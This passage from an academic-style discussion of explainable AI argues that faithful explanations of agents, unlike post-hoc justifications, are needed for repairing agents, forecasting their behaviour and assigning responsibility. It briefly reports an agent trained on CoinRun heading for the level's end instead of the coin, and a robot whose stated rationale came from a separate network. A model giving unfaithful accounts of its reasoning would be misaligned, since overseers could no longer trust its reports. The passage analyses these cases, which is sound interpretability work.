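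An engineer repairing an agent first needs to know where it performs badly, and sometimes that is enough. Extra training from the critical moments of failed runs can improve an agent even if the engineer never learns why it failed. Knowing the reason allows a more precise repair, like the one Delfosse and colleagues made to their Pong agents.

A false explanation leads engineers to look for faults in the wrong place. The participant who hoped to fix a problem in the robot's reasoning would not have found that reasoning in the robot, because a separate network wrote the rationale. Rudin makes the related complaint that surrogates give engineers two models to troubleshoot instead of one.

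In Gyevnar and Towers's test most relevant to repair, people identify what would have to change for the agent to act differently. They illustrate it with a small grid world where an agent controls a soldier who protects a villager from skeletons. Participants might have to choose between removing the nearest skeleton, removing a bridge and moving the villager. If the choices separate things that normally go together, the test can expose false beliefs that next-action prediction misses. For example, someone might think the robot that reads the door is reading the lamp.

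A justification and a faithful explanation can also predict different behavior in new surroundings, which is why forecasts need a faithful explanation. An agent that can work out the best action almost anywhere seems to be an exception, because it will usually do what is best, and so a justification will usually predict what it does. But whether a particular robot has this ability depends on how it makes decisions, and good results in one building don't show that it does.

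Gyevnar and Towers propose training several agents with different rewards, rewarding one for protecting the villager and another for dying as soon as possible, for example, and asking people to pick the goal from a list. This takes the reward used in training as the right answer, so people who can forecast an agent's behaviour may still fail the test. Anyone who correctly said that the CoinRun agent was heading for the end of the level would get no credit, because it was rewarded in training for reaching the coin.

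Even a faithful explanation of one action lets us predict only some of an agent's later behavior. If we know that the robot followed tape at this junction, we can predict what it will do at other junctions with tape. But the new building may also contain mirrors or glass doors, and explanations of the robot's past turns may not help us predict how it will respond to them.

#### Responsibility

Suppose a self-driving car hits a cyclist. The cameras may have missed the cyclist, the network may have misclassified the cyclist as a shadow, or it may have identified the cyclist correctly and driven on because its training hardly penalised collisions. Investigators would look to whoever chose the cameras in the first case, whoever trained the network in the second, and whoever designed the reward in the third. A false explanation could therefore lead people to blame the wrong party, as Yau and colleagues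 warned. "There was no time to stop" might be true in all three cases, so it would not help investigators tell them apart. A court may not need any of these details if the law makes the car's owner pay whatever the cause.

A faithful explanation doesn't settle whether an action was acceptable. If a bank's program refuses someone a loan because of her postcode, a true account of the refusal gives her grounds to object. If the bank says instead that she has too much debt, the argument will be about a reason the program never used. Sullivan discusses explanations meant to tell people how to get a better decision next time, for example by paying off debt. If the applicant's debt made no difference to the refusal, paying it off won't get her the loan.
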